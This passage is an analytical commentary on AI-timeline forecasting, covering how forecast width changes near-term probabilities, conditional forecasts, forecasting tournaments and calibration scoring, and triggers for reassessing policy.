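The width of a forecast matters much more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the logarithm of the time left follows a bell curve, with Ord's median of 12 years and his 20% chance of arrival within five years.

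| Width of the forecast | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of Ord's | 0.03% | 5% |
| Ord's | 4% | 20% |
| Twice Ord's | 19% | 34% |

The book keeps between 66% and 95% of its value in all three cases, so an author with no good alternative should write it whichever width is right. For a government deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI within two years, the chance of its arrival ranges from negligible to almost one in five. All three forecasts have the same median, so the government's decision depends on the width. Wide forecasts can therefore guide decisions, contrary to the claim that they don't, but widening them carelessly is dangerous. Someone who doubles the range to seem humble more than quadruples the estimated chance of a near-term emergency.

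Sarma and colleagues think policymakers neglect forecasts for a different reason, which is that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how timelines would differ under different levels of investment. They would also match the response to the problem, with security agencies assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines and labour policy mostly waiting for visible effects, as long as governments build programmes such as retraining in advance. Both approaches depend more on the tails of a distribution than on its median.

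### Keeping track of who is accurate

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, so Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of people who did well in these tournaments. They also recommend standard question formats to reduce the effects of wording.

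Weights of this kind need more data than the field has had so far. The review's evidence that some types of forecaster are better calibrated comes largely from Steinhardt's comparison, which covered two benchmarks in one year. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. On 20 independent questions, she has about a three-in-four chance of scoring 15 hits or fewer, compared with 4% for a calibrated forecaster. Twenty questions would therefore usually be enough to detect her overconfidence, but two would provide almost no evidence of it. AI results also tend to be correlated, so a tournament would need well over 20 questions, spread across several years and kinds of task.

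Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people who forecast accurately a year ahead may not forecast AGI accurately. Organisers could test part of this by asking the same people to forecast six, 12 and 24 months ahead. If the best forecasters at six months were no better than average at 24, there would be little reason to trust their forecasts for the 2040s.

The review is less consistent about when forecasters and planners should change their minds. Its summary recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against treating indicators as trip wires, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger only commits planners to revisiting the forecast, and they decide on policy afterwards.

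Sarma and colleagues also treat the narrowing gap between optimistic and pessimistic timelines as a real signal. But the gap in years can shrink just because everyone's dates move closer to the present, even if the experts disagree as much as before relative to the time left. A tracking system that stored complete distributions would let planners check whether the experts had actually moved toward agreement.
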